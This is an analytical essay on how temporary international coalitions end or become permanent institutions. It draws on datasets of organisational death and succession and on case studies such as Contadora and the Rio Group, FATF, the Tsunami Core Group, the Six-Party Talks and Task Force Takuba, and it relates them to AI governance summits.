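Older datasets usually recorded a successor only if legal documents named one. Governments often avoid naming one because the new organisation may have different members, who may not want to take on the old one's debts and pensions. Dijkstra and colleagues found that two leading datasets disagree on a fifth of the organisations that ended. One lists the League of Nations as replaced, for example, while the other lists it as dead.

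Their alternative gives an ended organisation up to three points for legal and institutional continuity: one if another institution takes over its functions for most of the original members, one if its structure continues, and one if legal documents connect the two institutions. It gives up to three more for assets: one for property (such as buildings or archives), one for a substantial share of the staff, and one for a full and automatic transfer.

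Dijkstra and colleagues applied this scoring to 26 major organisations that had ended. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them and partly replaced twelve. Governments dismantled the other five, including the Warsaw Pact, and all five scored zero.

Debre and Dijkstra count the League of Nations and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics among the four large organisations in their sample that died, but both have a partial afterlife on the newer scale. The United Nations took over the League's Geneva headquarters and about 200 of its officials. UNESCO took over the Bureau's functions, but the only physical assets it received were a couple of boxes of archives.

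The International Refugee Organization is an example of a body that partly survived its closure. Governments set it up in 1946 as a temporary UN agency for people displaced in Europe by the Second World War. It ran camps, helped refugees resettle and employed nearly 2,900 international officials in 1949. The United States paid more than half of its budget and grew dissatisfied with it, but did not want to give more responsibility to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union had a strong position. The organisation closed in 1952.

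By then the General Assembly had created the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees. In a resolution of December 1949, the Assembly said that members should decide how to protect refugees once the older organisation had stopped work. The new office inherited the case files and was also in Geneva. But the first High Commissioner, Gerrit Jan van Heuven Goedhart, said that the United Nations had not wanted a successor, and that his office did not run camps or charter ships. The office had a budget of $300,000, while its predecessor had had more than $150 million for operations alone. Dijkstra and colleagues score the case two out of three for legal and institutional continuity and one out of three for assets.

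Many refugees still needed help, however, and the office soon had to develop its own operations. It had 99 officials by 1953 and later became a large organisation, against American wishes. The case fits Dijkstra and colleagues' distinction between an organisation that ends because the problem has gone and one that ends because its members are unhappy with it. In the second situation, governments still need the work done, so they have a reason to build something else. Most of the work in Europe was finished by 1952, but enough remained to create that need.

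The refugee agency had one task and a limited life, which makes it more like an ad hoc coalition than most of the 26 are. But it also had thousands of staff, and case files that another body could use. A coalition with only a chair and a mailing list has much less for a successor to inherit.

### Informal bodies

Informal organisations seem to last well. Vabulas and Snidal followed the 149 in their dataset until 2017 and found that 94 were continuing without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. Another 36, or 24 percent, had become more formal: 21 added a secretariat, four adopted a treaty, and 11 did both. Only 19, or 13 percent, had died without a replacement. That figure rises to 18 percent if five years of inactivity counts as death, instead of the ten they normally require.

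Only 11 of the 149 bodies acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, and those 11 took more than 20 years on average. At that pace, an AI group founded in 2023 would have both in the 2040s, so the lack of a treaty after three years is not evidence that it has failed. It isn't a reason for confidence either, because so few bodies got that far.

Vabulas and Snidal compare their 13 percent death rate for informal organisations with a 34 percent rate for formal ones, taken from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's older count. They warn that informal organisations are younger on average and have had less time to die. The older count also treats a formal organisation as dead if another body replaced or absorbed it, whereas Vabulas and Snidal exclude replaced groups from their 19 deaths. Removing successions and mergers from the older count leaves 117 deaths among 561 formal organisations, or about 21 percent.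 That is still higher than 13 percent, but the gap is less than half as large.

None of this gives a survival rate for ad hoc coalitions, because Vabulas and Snidal include only bodies that meet repeatedly, not one-off conferences. The ADHOCISM dataset is more promising because it covers ad hoc coalitions specifically. Maglia, Reykers and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Coalitions in crises response*, combine it with records of armed conflict to examine how civil wars develop after a coalition intervenes. Their conference abstract reports no results on what became of the coalitions themselves, and knowing whether a coalition shortened a war would not show whether its members later built an institution.

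### Why 21 out of 26 are not the odds for an AI coalition

It would be easy to read the afterlife study as good news for the AI groups. If 21 of 26 organisations left something behind, an AI coalition might seem to have about an 80 percent chance of doing the same. But the studies count different things:

| Study | Bodies covered | Ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 formal organisations | 218 | 101 replaced or merged |
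| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 formal organisations | 61 | 25 replaced or integrated |
| Dijkstra and colleagues | Major formal organisations only | 26 | 9 fully replaced, 12 partly |
| Vabulas and Snidal | 149 informal organisations | 19 | Deaths without replacement only |

In the two broader samples of formal organisations, between 41 and 46 percent of those that ended had a recognised successor or became part of another body. The 81 percent figure is higher partly because Dijkstra and colleagues also count partial and informal inheritance. It is probably also higher because they studied major organisations, which they chose as the most likely to leave something behind.

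By the Correlates of War coding, 29 of the 153 major formal international organisations have ended (19 percent), compared with 171 of the other 381 (45 percent). To count as major, an organisation needed at least half of the world's states as members, a high degree of institutionalisation or at least 50 staff. The Bletchley summit brought together 28 states and had no permanent staff, and the network of AI safety institutes had ten founding members.

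A more serious problem is that many failed coalitions are missing from the lists. Roger and Rowan (2020) point out that the prevailing counts include only organisations with a legally binding founding agreement. Vabulas and Snidal also looked for informal groups, using yearbooks, diplomatic sources and expert advice, but they acknowledge that their list may favour groups that left records. A coalition that met twice and drifted apart leaves few records, so it is harder to find than one that grew into an institution and probably appears in that institution's official history.

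Suppose a historian finds 26 ad hoc coalitions, 21 of which left a legacy, but misses another *m*, of which a share *r* also left one. The true success rate is then (21 + *r* × *m*) / (26 + *m*), not 21/26.

| Forgotten coalitions (hypothetical) | Success rate if none left a legacy | Success rate if one in ten did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 10 | 58% | 61% |
| 30 | 38% | 43% |
| 80 | 20% | 27% |

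Sixteen forgotten failures would bring the rate down to one half. None of these figures is an estimate, because nobody knows how many coalitions the lists have missed. The correction could also be smaller, because officials from some forgotten coalitions may have kept phoning each other for years, which would count as a habit of consultation even though no dataset records it.

Researchers could get a better count by listing every coalition that governments launched in a given year, before knowing how any turned out, and checking on all of them ten years later. Studies of AI diplomacy need the same precaution, because the groups people discuss in 2026 are mostly those that kept meeting. A coalition that ministers announced in 2023 and then forgot would be easy to leave out.

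## Which temporary groups became permanent?

Three well-known cases show how a temporary group can continue, but not how often this happens. Four Latin American governments formed the Contadora Group in 1983 to stop the wars in Central America. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to study money laundering. The United States, Japan, India and Australia started the Tsunami Core Group in December 2004 and closed it just over a week later. Only FATF still exists as the same body. A wider forum with the same core members replaced Contadora, and it is debatable whether the Core Group led to today's Quad.

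### From Contadora to the Rio Group

In 1979 the Sandinistas, a group of left-wing revolutionaries, overthrew Nicaragua's dictator. The United States later armed their opponents, the contras, who attacked Nicaragua from Honduras. It also supported El Salvador's government against guerrillas. Other governments in the region feared that the fighting would spread and that American troops would follow. On 8 and 9 January 1983 the foreign ministers of Colombia, Mexico, Panama and Venezuela met on the Panamanian island of Contadora and called for a negotiated peace without outside interference.

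All four countries were close to the fighting. Mexico borders Guatemala, which had an insurgency of its own. Panama hosted the US Southern Command and worried that a regional war would give Washington an excuse to keep the canal bases it had promised to close. *As políticas externas do Brasil e do México para a América Latina* (Agra, 2020) adds that Mexico liked the arrangement because no country would try to solve the region's problems alone.

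The four ministers also kept the dispute out of existing organisations. Nicaragua wanted to take it to the United Nations, and Honduras preferred the Organization of American States (OAS), to which the United States belongs. Marco Gerardo Monroy Cabra, who was Colombia's alternate representative to the OAS, credits the ministers with preventing both moves. Both organisations later passed resolutions supporting the group.

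The ministers worked quickly at first. In 1983 they met five times among themselves and five times with their Central American counterparts, and in September the joint talks produced a list of 21 objectives for a peace treaty. A new draft followed a year later. The United States and four Central American governments approved the draft at first, then changed their minds once Nicaragua had also accepted it, according to Cardoso's *Construção da confiança na América Latina* (2013).

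The talks stalled, but the group attracted more supporters. Some governments proposed admitting Argentina and others as full members. Mexico objected that the existing membership worked well, but it accepted a separate "support mechanism". In July 1985 Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Uruguay formed the Contadora Support Group in Lima. Joining required little of them, since they promised neither troops nor money. Brazil had just returned to civilian rule, and Agra thinks staying out would have harmed it more than joining, because it would have given Brazilian diplomacy a bad image in the region. Cardoso adds that Brazil's neighbours already resented its former military government for openly favouring authoritarian solutions.

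American pressure nearly split the original four later that year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split Healed, Latin Mediation Group Rebounds* (1985), all of them had sponsored a United Nations resolution that criticised American military manoeuvres in Honduras. Panama, Colombia and Venezuela withdrew their support after the American ambassador objected, leaving Mexico on its own. The four settled the quarrel within about a week.

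The first sign that the group might outlast its task came in February 1986, when foreign and economic ministers from seven of the eight countries met in Punta del Este, Uruguay. They discussed Central America, but also how debtor countries could negotiate jointly with their creditors. Mexico had stopped payments on its foreign debt in 1982, and Brazil, Argentina, Peru and Venezuela had soon run into difficulties too. The new subject came partly from outside Contadora, since Latin American debtors had set up their own forum, the Cartagena Consensus, in 1984.

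At a meeting in Rio de Janeiro that December, the eight governments founded a Permanent Mechanism of Consultation and Political Coordination, first called the Group of Eight and later the Rio Group. Venezuela's foreign minister had announced the meeting as a discussion of peace in Central America, according to a Reuters item, the Los Angeles Times' *Contadora Group to Meet*. Cardoso places the meeting in March 1987, but Agra gives the date as 18 December 1986, which fits the Reuters announcement. A Colombian foreign ministry page, Cancillería's *Rio Group*, also gives 1986 and describes the new body as based on Contadora and its Support Group.

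Cardoso quotes Venezuela's foreign minister, who said in November 1987 that few people had noticed that the purpose in Rio was something other than Central America. The Contadora negotiations, he said, were too important an investment in foreign policy to waste on a single subject. He was speaking after the event and had an interest in making the change look deliberate. But the founding declaration supports his account, since in it the governments promised a process of "regular consultations" and did not tie them to the peace talks. The governments were also becoming marginal in Central America, which gave them a less flattering reason to move on.

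The Rio Group had no headquarters and no permanent staff. One member ran the secretariat each year, with help from the previous and next holders, and national foreign ministries did the work. The group's decisions did not bind its members. Its agenda still grew quickly. In April 1987 the ministers added debt, technology, food security, poverty and the legal side of regional integration, and over the next two years they took up drug trafficking, the environment and trade. Spillover theory distinguishes scope from authority, and the group gained only scope.

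The group did create a habit of consultation. Its presidents and foreign ministers met regularly, and it began official talks with the European Economic Community. Monroy Cabra, writing after the 1990 summit, thought it had helped its members act together in the OAS and the United Nations. This is an insider's judgement, but an example from Agra is consistent with it. In 1988 the OAS unanimously re-elected its Brazilian secretary-general, which Agra counts among the diplomatic benefits Brazil gained from its work for peace in Central America.

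### What Contadora lost, and how much it explains

The eight governments lost control of the peace process just as they made their consultations permanent. In February 1987 Óscar Arias, president of Costa Rica, proposed his own plan, and that August the five Central American presidents signed an agreement at Esquipulas in Guatemala. The plan kept much of what Contadora had proposed. The eight foreign ministers joined the five Central American ministers and representatives of the United Nations and the OAS on the commission that would verify the agreement. Monroy Cabra concedes that Contadora and its Support Group did not settle the conflict, but argues that their work prepared the way for Esquipulas.

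The larger claim that Contadora prevented an American invasion of Nicaragua is harder to support. Cardoso reports that some observers believed it, but he also cites a Brazilian journalist who was in Nicaragua in early 1984 and heard that President Reagan had dropped the idea after the Pentagon estimated that 10,000 Americans might die. If that account is right, diplomacy may have made little difference.

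Panama, one of the group's founders, had stopped taking part by early 1986, and the other members later suspended it during the crisis over its military ruler, Manuel Noriega. Fear of American intervention had been one of their reasons for meeting on Contadora, but they did little about the crisis, which ended with an American invasion in December 1989. In October 1990 the Rio Group's presidents welcomed a plan by President Bush for debt relief and freer trade. Cardoso writes that by then the group was far from its original purpose and much more concerned with economic reform, in cooperation with Washington.

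The Rio Group lost influence during the 1990s as Mexico turned towards its North American neighbours and Brazil concentrated on South America. Agra traces the revival of region-wide cooperation to a 2008 summit of Latin American and Caribbean leaders (CALC). CALC led to the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) in 2011. Cardoso describes CELAC simply as the Rio Group under a new name from 2010.

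CELAC succeeded the Rio Group and took over its work of political consultation. Like the Rio Group, it has a rotating presidency and excludes the United States. But it has 33 members, and the governments that pushed for it took office long after the Central American wars. Contadora therefore partly explains CELAC's form but explains little about why governments wanted it.

The connection with the Rio Group is much closer, and several participants and scholars emphasise it. The Mexican diplomat Rosario Green, in *Nuevas Formas de Concertación Regional*, calls the Contadora negotiations the starting point for the Group of Eight. Alicia Frohmann, in *De Contadora al Grupo de los Ocho*, describes them as a "relearning" of how to coordinate policy in the region, though she also credits the debtors' forum and a 1984 economic conference in Quito.

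Cardoso supplies the best evidence for a more sceptical reading. In May 1981, well before the Contadora meeting, Venezuela proposed regular political consultations between Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and itself, all of which later belonged to the Rio Group. Brazil rejected the idea as "elitist". Mexico and Venezuela had also been cooperating since 1980 on cheap oil for Central America and the Caribbean, so they already knew before Contadora that they could work together.

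By the time Brazil joined the Support Group in 1985, Washington had angered many Latin American governments by backing Britain against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982. The debt crisis had given them a common problem, and civilians had replaced the generals in Argentina and Brazil. These changes might have produced a consultative group even without a war in Central America, but they don't explain why it had these eight members or why it appeared in December 1986. Contadora explains both, and it gave foreign ministers four years of practice in working together.

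### The Financial Action Task Force

FATF began with a narrower task. At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders wanted to stop drug traffickers from hiding their profits in the banking system. Many countries had no laws against money laundering, so investigators often lost track of the money once it crossed a border. The leaders created FATF to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments were already doing and recommend further measures. Its report was due by April 1990.

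The first members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) were the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, both important banking centres. Within a year, the group agreed on 40 recommendations for combating money laundering. FATF's *30 Years* (2019), an anniversary history, describes them as the first consolidated international approach to the problem.

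In 1991, the task force began to monitor whether its members were carrying out the recommendations. This was the first clear sign that it would continue. Unlike writing a report, monitoring has no natural end, because laws, banks and criminals keep changing.

FATF was still formally temporary. According to the legal website LatestLaws, it had a fixed lifespan and could continue only if ministers specifically decided to extend it. The last fixed term ran from 2012 to 2020. At each renewal, governments could have closed the task force or changed its duties, and they repeatedly chose to give it more.

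| | At the start | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 16 | 38 |
| Secretariat | 3 full-time staff | About 50 staff |
| Subject | Money laundering, mainly by drug traffickers | Money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction |
| Reach | Its own members | 205 jurisdictions, through nine regional bodies |
| Term | A report due in April 1990 | Open-ended from 2020 |

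The secretariat works at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an older organisation. Under FATF's *Mandate* (2019), the OECD provides the staff services and FATF's members pay for them, but the staff take instructions from FATF's president. A new body could therefore have offices, contracts and payroll without negotiating a treaty. The secretariat keeps the records and helps ensure that assessments in different countries apply the same standards.

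In these assessments, which FATF calls mutual evaluations, experts from other governments examine whether a country has the required laws and whether those laws work in practice. FATF then publishes the evaluation. Members take turns assessing one another, so a government that judges a partner leniently can't be sure of the same treatment when it is assessed. The reviews also create a lot of contact between officials. By 2019 the plenary met three times a year, and in a typical week of meetings more than 700 officials worked through about 180 papers.

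In 2000 FATF began publishing a list of countries and territories it considered uncooperative. It now publishes two lists, one of high-risk countries and one of countries under closer monitoring. FATF cannot fine a government or force it to change its laws, but banks check transactions with listed countries more closely, which makes trade and borrowing slower and more expensive. Ministers let FATF use this power while its mandate still had an expiry date.

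### New tasks and an open-ended mandate

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments asked FATF to work on terrorist financing as well, and it issued special recommendations before the end of the year. It could act so quickly because banks were already reporting suspicious transactions and many countries had a financial intelligence unit to analyse the reports. FATF attributes the new task to its success against money laundering. That may explain why governments chose FATF, but the need for the work came from the attacks.

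In 2012 FATF extended its mandate again, to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, with Iran and North Korea in mind. This expansion was spillover, because FATF gained new subjects and also more authority over what states do at home. In 2015 it reviewed the terrorist financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, and it reports that 96 countries then passed new legislation. In March 2019 the UN Security Council made FATF's principle of criminalising all types of terrorist financing binding under international law.

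FATF began reviewing its mandate in 2016, partly to strengthen its institutional basis and legal status, according to its report to the G20 (FATF, 2019). In April 2019 the ministers made the mandate open-ended from 2020, "recognising that the FATF has evolved from a temporary forum". They also extended the president's term from one year to two and agreed to meet every two years. Yet the same document states that the mandate is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. After thirty years FATF had a permanent staff and no end date, but it did not meet the strict definition of a formal intergovernmental organisation because it had no treaty.

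FATF ministers have continued to meet. In Washington in April 2026, they agreed to give particular attention to fraud, according to the Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action* (2026).

Becoming permanent had drawbacks for FATF. Ministers no longer have to decide whether it should exist, although they can still review its mandate at their meetings. The small group formed in 1989 is now the centre of a system of 205 jurisdictions, most of which belong only to a regional body. The regional bodies attend the plenary, but these jurisdictions have no individual vote on the standards they are expected to apply. Larger membership has also brought geopolitics into a technical body. Russia joined in 2003 and held the presidency in 2013–14, but the other members suspended it in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine.

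FATF's standards have harmed some people they were not meant to affect. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and poor customers because checking these clients costs more than their business is worth, and some governments have used rules on terrorist financing against civic groups. FATF started a project on these unintended consequences in 2021.

A sceptic could also argue that FATF's survival shows little about whether it reduces crime. Its anniversary history reports that Spain secured eight times as many money-laundering convictions in 2015 as in 2002, and seized almost 18 times as much money. These are signs of more enforcement, but they could have appeared whether laundering had fallen, stayed level or grown. The history also cites a United Nations estimate of $300 billion for the world's drug proceeds in 1987, and an American estimate of $300 billion a year in illicit proceeds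 for the United States alone in 2015. These estimates cover different crimes and areas, so they can't establish a trend. FATF clearly went from temporary to permanent, but it is much less certain that it has solved the problem it was created to solve.

It also needed powerful sponsors to last. The G7 created it, and its members included the world's largest financial centres, so being listed by it has consequences. A group of smaller states with the same recommendations, secretariat and peer reviews would have had much less effect on outsiders.

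### The Tsunami Core Group

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Three days later President Bush announced that the United States, Japan, India and Australia would coordinate the first relief. All four had ships, aircraft or money they could send quickly. Senior officials from the four foreign ministries spoke by conference call, compared what each country could provide and tried to fill the gaps.

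Canada, the Netherlands and the United Nations soon joined the group. Even so, Clare Short, a former British development minister, complained that the United States was setting up a rival to the United Nations. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, ended the argument on 6 January 2005 by announcing at an emergency summit in Jakarta that the group would fold its work into the United Nations relief effort. The group had no secretariat and left no staff, budget or building for another body to inherit. Marc Grossman, the American diplomat who took part in the calls, later counted its closure among its successes.

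There is little sign that the group continued in the months that followed. CSIS (2005), a Washington think tank, summarised a discussion of Asia's regional groupings held soon after the disaster. One participant from the region said the relief effort had shown that the United States was indispensable in East Asia and could work multilaterally when necessary. This was praise for American capability, not a proposal that the same four countries keep meeting.

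The first version of the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, or Quad, grew out of a proposal by Shinzo Abe, who became Japan's prime minister in September 2006 and wanted closer ties between Asia's democracies. Officials from Japan, India, Australia and the United States met in Manila in May 2007. That September, the four countries' navies and Singapore's exercised together in the Bay of Bengal as part of Malabar, an exercise that India and the United States had begun in the 1990s.

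The original Quadrilateral Security Dialogue between Australia, India, Japan and the United States lasted less than a year. China protested to all four governments, Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe resigned in September 2007, and his successor was less interested. In February 2008 Australia's new foreign minister said, with his Chinese counterpart beside him, that Australia would not propose another round of talks. Australia often gets the blame for the lapse, but Indian and American officials also had doubts about antagonising China, and none of the other three governments kept the dialogue going.

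Officials from the four countries met again in Manila in November 2017, after all four had grown more worried about China. Foreign ministers began meeting in 2019 and national leaders in 2021. The revived Quad has worked on vaccines, technology, infrastructure and maritime security, but it has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Australia rejoined the Malabar exercise in 2020, although Malabar remains separate from the Quad.

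By 2026 the Quad was active but less prominent than it had been a few years earlier. Its leaders met in Delaware in September 2024. India was due to host a summit in 2025, but none took place that year, amid a trade dispute between the United States and India. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026 and announced closer cooperation on maritime surveillance.

### Is the Quad a successor?

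In a joint newspaper article in March 2021, the leaders of the four Quad countries traced the group to the 2004 tsunami relief effort and wrote that it had been reborn in 2017. The same four countries had led that effort, which gave officials a practical reason to think of them as a group. It also showed that India, which had long avoided anything that looked like an alliance, would run an operation with the United States and its treaty allies Japan and Australia. In 2022 the Quad's leaders announced a partnership on disaster relief, the group's original task.

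But a humanitarian origin story that leaders tell 16 years later is weak evidence that the Quad grew out of the Core Group, particularly when it helps them answer China's accusation that the Quad is a military bloc. The Core Group had also grown to include Canada, the Netherlands and the United Nations, none of which belong to the Quad. If the relief effort had created a standing relationship, there would probably have been some four-way contact in 2005 and 2006, but the known meetings began under Abe.

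Abe could also have chosen the same four countries for other reasons. The United States, Japan and Australia already held three-way security talks, and Washington was moving closer to India through a civil nuclear agreement. A Japanese leader who wanted a group of maritime democracies in Asia could have added India to the existing three without thinking about the tsunami. Japanese government records of why Abe's officials chose these members would help settle the question.

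On present evidence, the Quad is not a successor institution to the Core Group, because it took over no staff, assets or continuing function. Any habit of consultation the Core Group left was too weak to survive without a new political initiative. The Core Group's operation lasted only days, but it may have made the Quad, which still meets two decades later, easier to imagine and to defend in public. The Quad exists mainly because four governments came to share a concern about China.

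## Which temporary groups ended, and what remained?

The Tsunami Core Group closed because the United Nations was ready to take over its work. A coalition can also close because governments quarrel, even though the problem it was working on remains. A planned ending gives members time to choose who will continue the work and to write instructions for them, which a quarrel rarely allows.

The Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme began in 2003 and collapsed in 2009, when North Korea walked out. Task Force Takuba, a European special forces mission, left Mali in 2022 after France fell out with the country's military rulers. The Nuclear Security Summits ran from 2010 to 2016 and ended on schedule, leaving action plans for five other bodies. Those summits are the closest match in form to the AI summits, since leaders met, made voluntary pledges and signed no treaty.

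### A plan for security in Northeast Asia

China hosted the Six-Party Talks, which also included the two Koreas, Japan, Russia and the United States. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons programme, and the six governments agreed to look for ways to cooperate on security in Northeast Asia. A year later North Korea tested a nuclear device. The talks recovered after American and North Korean diplomats met in Berlin in January 2007, and on 13 February the six governments reached a new agreement under which North Korea would take its first steps towards disarmament and receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil within 60 days.

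The agreement, which appears in the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*, also created five working groups. Four dealt with denuclearisation, North Korea's relations with the United States, its relations with Japan, and economic and energy aid. The fifth was to plan a "Northeast Asia Peace and Security Mechanism". The governments did not specify the mechanism's powers, staff or meetings, and left the working group to make proposals.

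Under the working groups' rules, slow progress in one group would not, in principle, hold up the others, so the security group could keep talking while disarmament stalled. But the governments would carry out all five groups' plans "as a whole in a coordinated manner", so a regional security body depended on the nuclear bargain from the beginning.

Russia chaired the security group. According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2007), all five groups had reported by October 2007, and the six governments endorsed their reports. A Russian contribution to Nautilus Institute's *New Approach to Security in Northeast Asia* (2012) credits the group with adopting guiding principles. Even if that is accurate, principles fall far short of a mechanism with an office or regular meetings. Nikitin, in work on Russian policy in the region, wrote that parts of a regional security system were taking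 shape "very slowly" in the talks and in two wider Asian forums.

The talks broke down over verification. Japan and the United States wanted North Korea to dismantle its programme completely, with all six countries able to check, before it received aid. China, Russia and South Korea preferred to give aid in stages as North Korea disarmed. In December 2008 the delegations failed to agree on how to verify what North Korea had declared. The following April North Korea launched a long-range rocket, the UN Security Council condemned the launch, and North Korea said it would never return to the talks. The security working group stopped too, although the dispute was not about its subject.

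### Who expected a regional institution?

Several officials and scholars had thought the talks could become permanent. *Constructing Multilateralism in an Anti-Region* (Evans 2016), an essay written in 2007, collects some of their proposals. Roh Moo-hyun, then South Korea's president, wanted a permanent body to control armaments and mediate disputes, which might later take up economic and environmental questions. Young-jin Choi, a senior South Korean diplomat, also saw the talks as the beginning of a wider security arrangement. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed an organisation of five powers, without North Korea, that would meet regularly.

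In *From Nuclear Talks to Regional Institutions*, Snyder (2009) argued that each of three stages of diplomacy over North Korea had strengthened regional cooperation, even though the governments still distrusted one another. The first was KEDO, an international consortium that undertook in the 1990s to build reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its nuclear programme. The second consisted of talks among four governments and a group in which the United States, Japan and South Korea coordinated their policies. The third was the Six-Party Talks. Snyder asked whether a lasting framework might need a fourth stage.

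The shift from KEDO to the Six-Party Talks can also be seen as a loss, because most of the institution disappeared. KEDO had a secretariat, and Japan alone gave it about $1 billion. Evans writes that for almost a decade it was the most important regional institution for security in Northeast Asia. Its members suspended the reactor project in late 2003 and later dissolved the organisation. The Six-Party Talks included China, Russia and North Korea, none of which had belonged to KEDO, but they had no staff or common budget.

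Evans did not expect Northeast Asia to form a regional security organisation. He thought that governments needed fear, opportunity and leadership to build one, and that the region lacked only leadership. The Bush administration preferred to assemble coalitions for particular missions. Japan could not lead because of its dispute with North Korea over Japanese citizens abducted by North Korean agents. Russia lacked the resources, and South Korea had neither a domestic consensus nor enough influence in Pyongyang.

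China was the most plausible leader. It had already helped turn an informal process on border questions, begun in 1996, into the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which has a secretariat in Beijing. But senior Chinese leaders avoided saying whether they wanted the Six-Party Talks to develop in a similar way. A Chinese colleague had once told Evans that multilateralism in Northeast Asia was "impossible but inevitable".

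Much of the disagreement was about whether a regional body could come before a nuclear settlement. Brookings' *The Six Party Process, Regional Security Mechanisms, and China-U.S. Cooperation* argued that it could, and that governments should not make denuclearisation a precondition. Nautilus Institute's *The Prospects for Institutionalizing the Six-Party Talks* (2007) argued that the talks could become an institution, but only if the parties first built trust by solving the nuclear issue, then agreed on a common agenda and basic principles. Haggard and Noland called the talks a possible "embryonic starting point". They recommended modest working groups on subjects such as energy, shipping and rail links, and considered permanent structures unlikely until governments had resolved the nuclear question. Moon's *The Six Party Talks and Implications* applied similar reasoning even to technical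 subjects like reactor safety, where functionalists would have expected cooperation to be easy.

The sceptics have been right so far. In 2016, after another North Korean nuclear test, President Park Geun-hye of South Korea proposed that the other five governments meet without North Korea, much as Fukuyama had suggested. The Diplomat's *Shaping Northeast Asia's Future* (2016) asked why the idea had so little regional support. Its failure suggests that North Korea was not the only obstacle, since the other five did not want the forum enough to start it themselves. Russia's 2016 foreign policy concept still promised efforts to establish a peace and security mechanism (Bulychev and Gorbacheva 2020). The region still had no formal security structure when ISDP's *The Case for Multilateralism* described the talks as "ultimately failed".

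### The China–Japan–South Korea secretariat

In September 2011, less than three years after the Six-Party Talks collapsed, three of the participants (China, Japan and South Korea) opened a permanent joint secretariat in Seoul. If the talks had left a successor institution, the secretariat would be the obvious candidate.

The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat of China, Japan and South Korea grew out of meetings that began before the Six-Party Talks. The three countries' leaders first met as a group in 1999, during a summit with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), four years before the talks started. By 2007 the three countries had a separate programme of cooperation. The Japanese foreign ministry's *2007 Progress Report of the Trilateral Cooperation* records that they discussed the Six-Party Talks and welcomed that year's agreements. But the secretariat did not inherit the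 working group's task or staff, and its members do not include the United States, Russia or North Korea.

Evans anticipated this route in 2007, when he expected institutions to grow through ASEAN's wider meetings rather than within Northeast Asia. He observed that Chinese and Japanese diplomats were working well together on East Asian cooperation while failing to resolve emotional disputes between their countries.

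The case that the Six-Party Talks left a habit of consultation is hardly stronger. The United States, Japan and South Korea were coordinating their North Korea policies before the talks began in 2003, so their later contact isn't evidence of what the talks achieved. Regular contact that included North Korea would have mattered, but that depended on North Korea, which had left the talks.

### How Task Force Takuba came together

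By 2019 France had been fighting jihadist groups in Mali for six years and wanted other European countries to share the risk. It had tried and failed to get the United Nations and European Union missions there to accompany Malian soldiers into combat. *Ad-hoc-Koalitionen in Europa* (Tull, 2022), a study based on 36 interviews with officials, officers and researchers, reports that France instead invited willing governments to send special forces under French command, outside both the EU and NATO. By 27 March 2020, 11 European countries had pledged to set up the force, according to The World (2023). Clingendael Spectator's *Takuba* adds that the force had no mandate from an international organisation and was planned to last three years.

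This coalition formed slowly, although supporters of ad hoc coalitions often praise their speed. French planners developed the idea in 2018, and the force did not become fully operational until April 2021. Governments had to negotiate what each would send and what France would provide in intelligence, air support and logistics. Norway and Belgium took a long time to form governments, and the pandemic caused further delay. By contrast, a French-led naval coalition in the Strait of Hormuz started work in early 2020, a month after eight governments signed its founding declaration. Working outside an existing organisation evidently doesn't guarantee speed when the task is a complicated ground operation.

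Tull puts Takuba's strength at 400 in April 2021 and more than 600 by mid-year. Africanews' *European counterterrorist force leaves Mali* (2022) gives about 800, while Briefly's *EU's Takuba anti-terror force quits junta-controlled Mali* reports a peak of nearly 900.

Many of the troops came from northern and central European countries with few ties to the Sahel. Tull concludes that their governments mainly wanted to strengthen their relationship with France. Russia had annexed Crimea, President Trump had cast doubt on NATO, and Britain had left the EU, so a second strong military partner looked useful. Sweden, for example, had long said that it would help its neighbours and EU partners in a crisis and expected the same in return. Officials also wanted their special forces to gain combat experience with foreign units.

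These motives made Takuba easier to leave. A government that mainly wanted good relations with Paris could achieve that by joining the fighting, whatever happened afterwards in Mali.

### Leaving Mali

Mali's army seized full power in a second coup in May 2021. France pressed for sanctions, and the junta gained support at home by opposing France. It also brought in mercenaries from the Russian Wagner Group.

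Takuba's members began to leave separately. Sweden announced in January 2022 that it would withdraw. A few days later, Denmark sent about a hundred people to join the force, according to Ecofin Agency's *Denmark sends military and medical backup to Mali* (2022). The Danish government said that Mali had clearly invited them, but the junta told them to leave. On 27 January, Denmark's armed forces announced a withdrawal that would take "several weeks", according to Overt Defense's *Denmark Withdraws Special Forces From Mali Counterterrorism Mission* (2022). Sawt Beirut reported that the Danish defence minister told reporters the remaining partners had given themselves 14 days to decide together what to do about counter-terrorism in the region.

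Takuba's joint operations stopped in mid-February. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Task Force Takuba suspended* (2022) attributes this to the junta's refusal to hold democratic elections and its cooperation with Wagner. On 17 February President Macron announced that French and European troops would withdraw from Mali, and Takuba's operations there ended four and a half months later, on 30 June. Governments had taken about three years to bring the force from an idea to full strength.

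Members could leave easily because the institution had little formal structure. They had no treaty to renounce, no joint headquarters staff to compensate and no council vote to hold, and each government could recall its own soldiers. Leaving in agreement with France also protected the relationship that had brought most of them to Mali.

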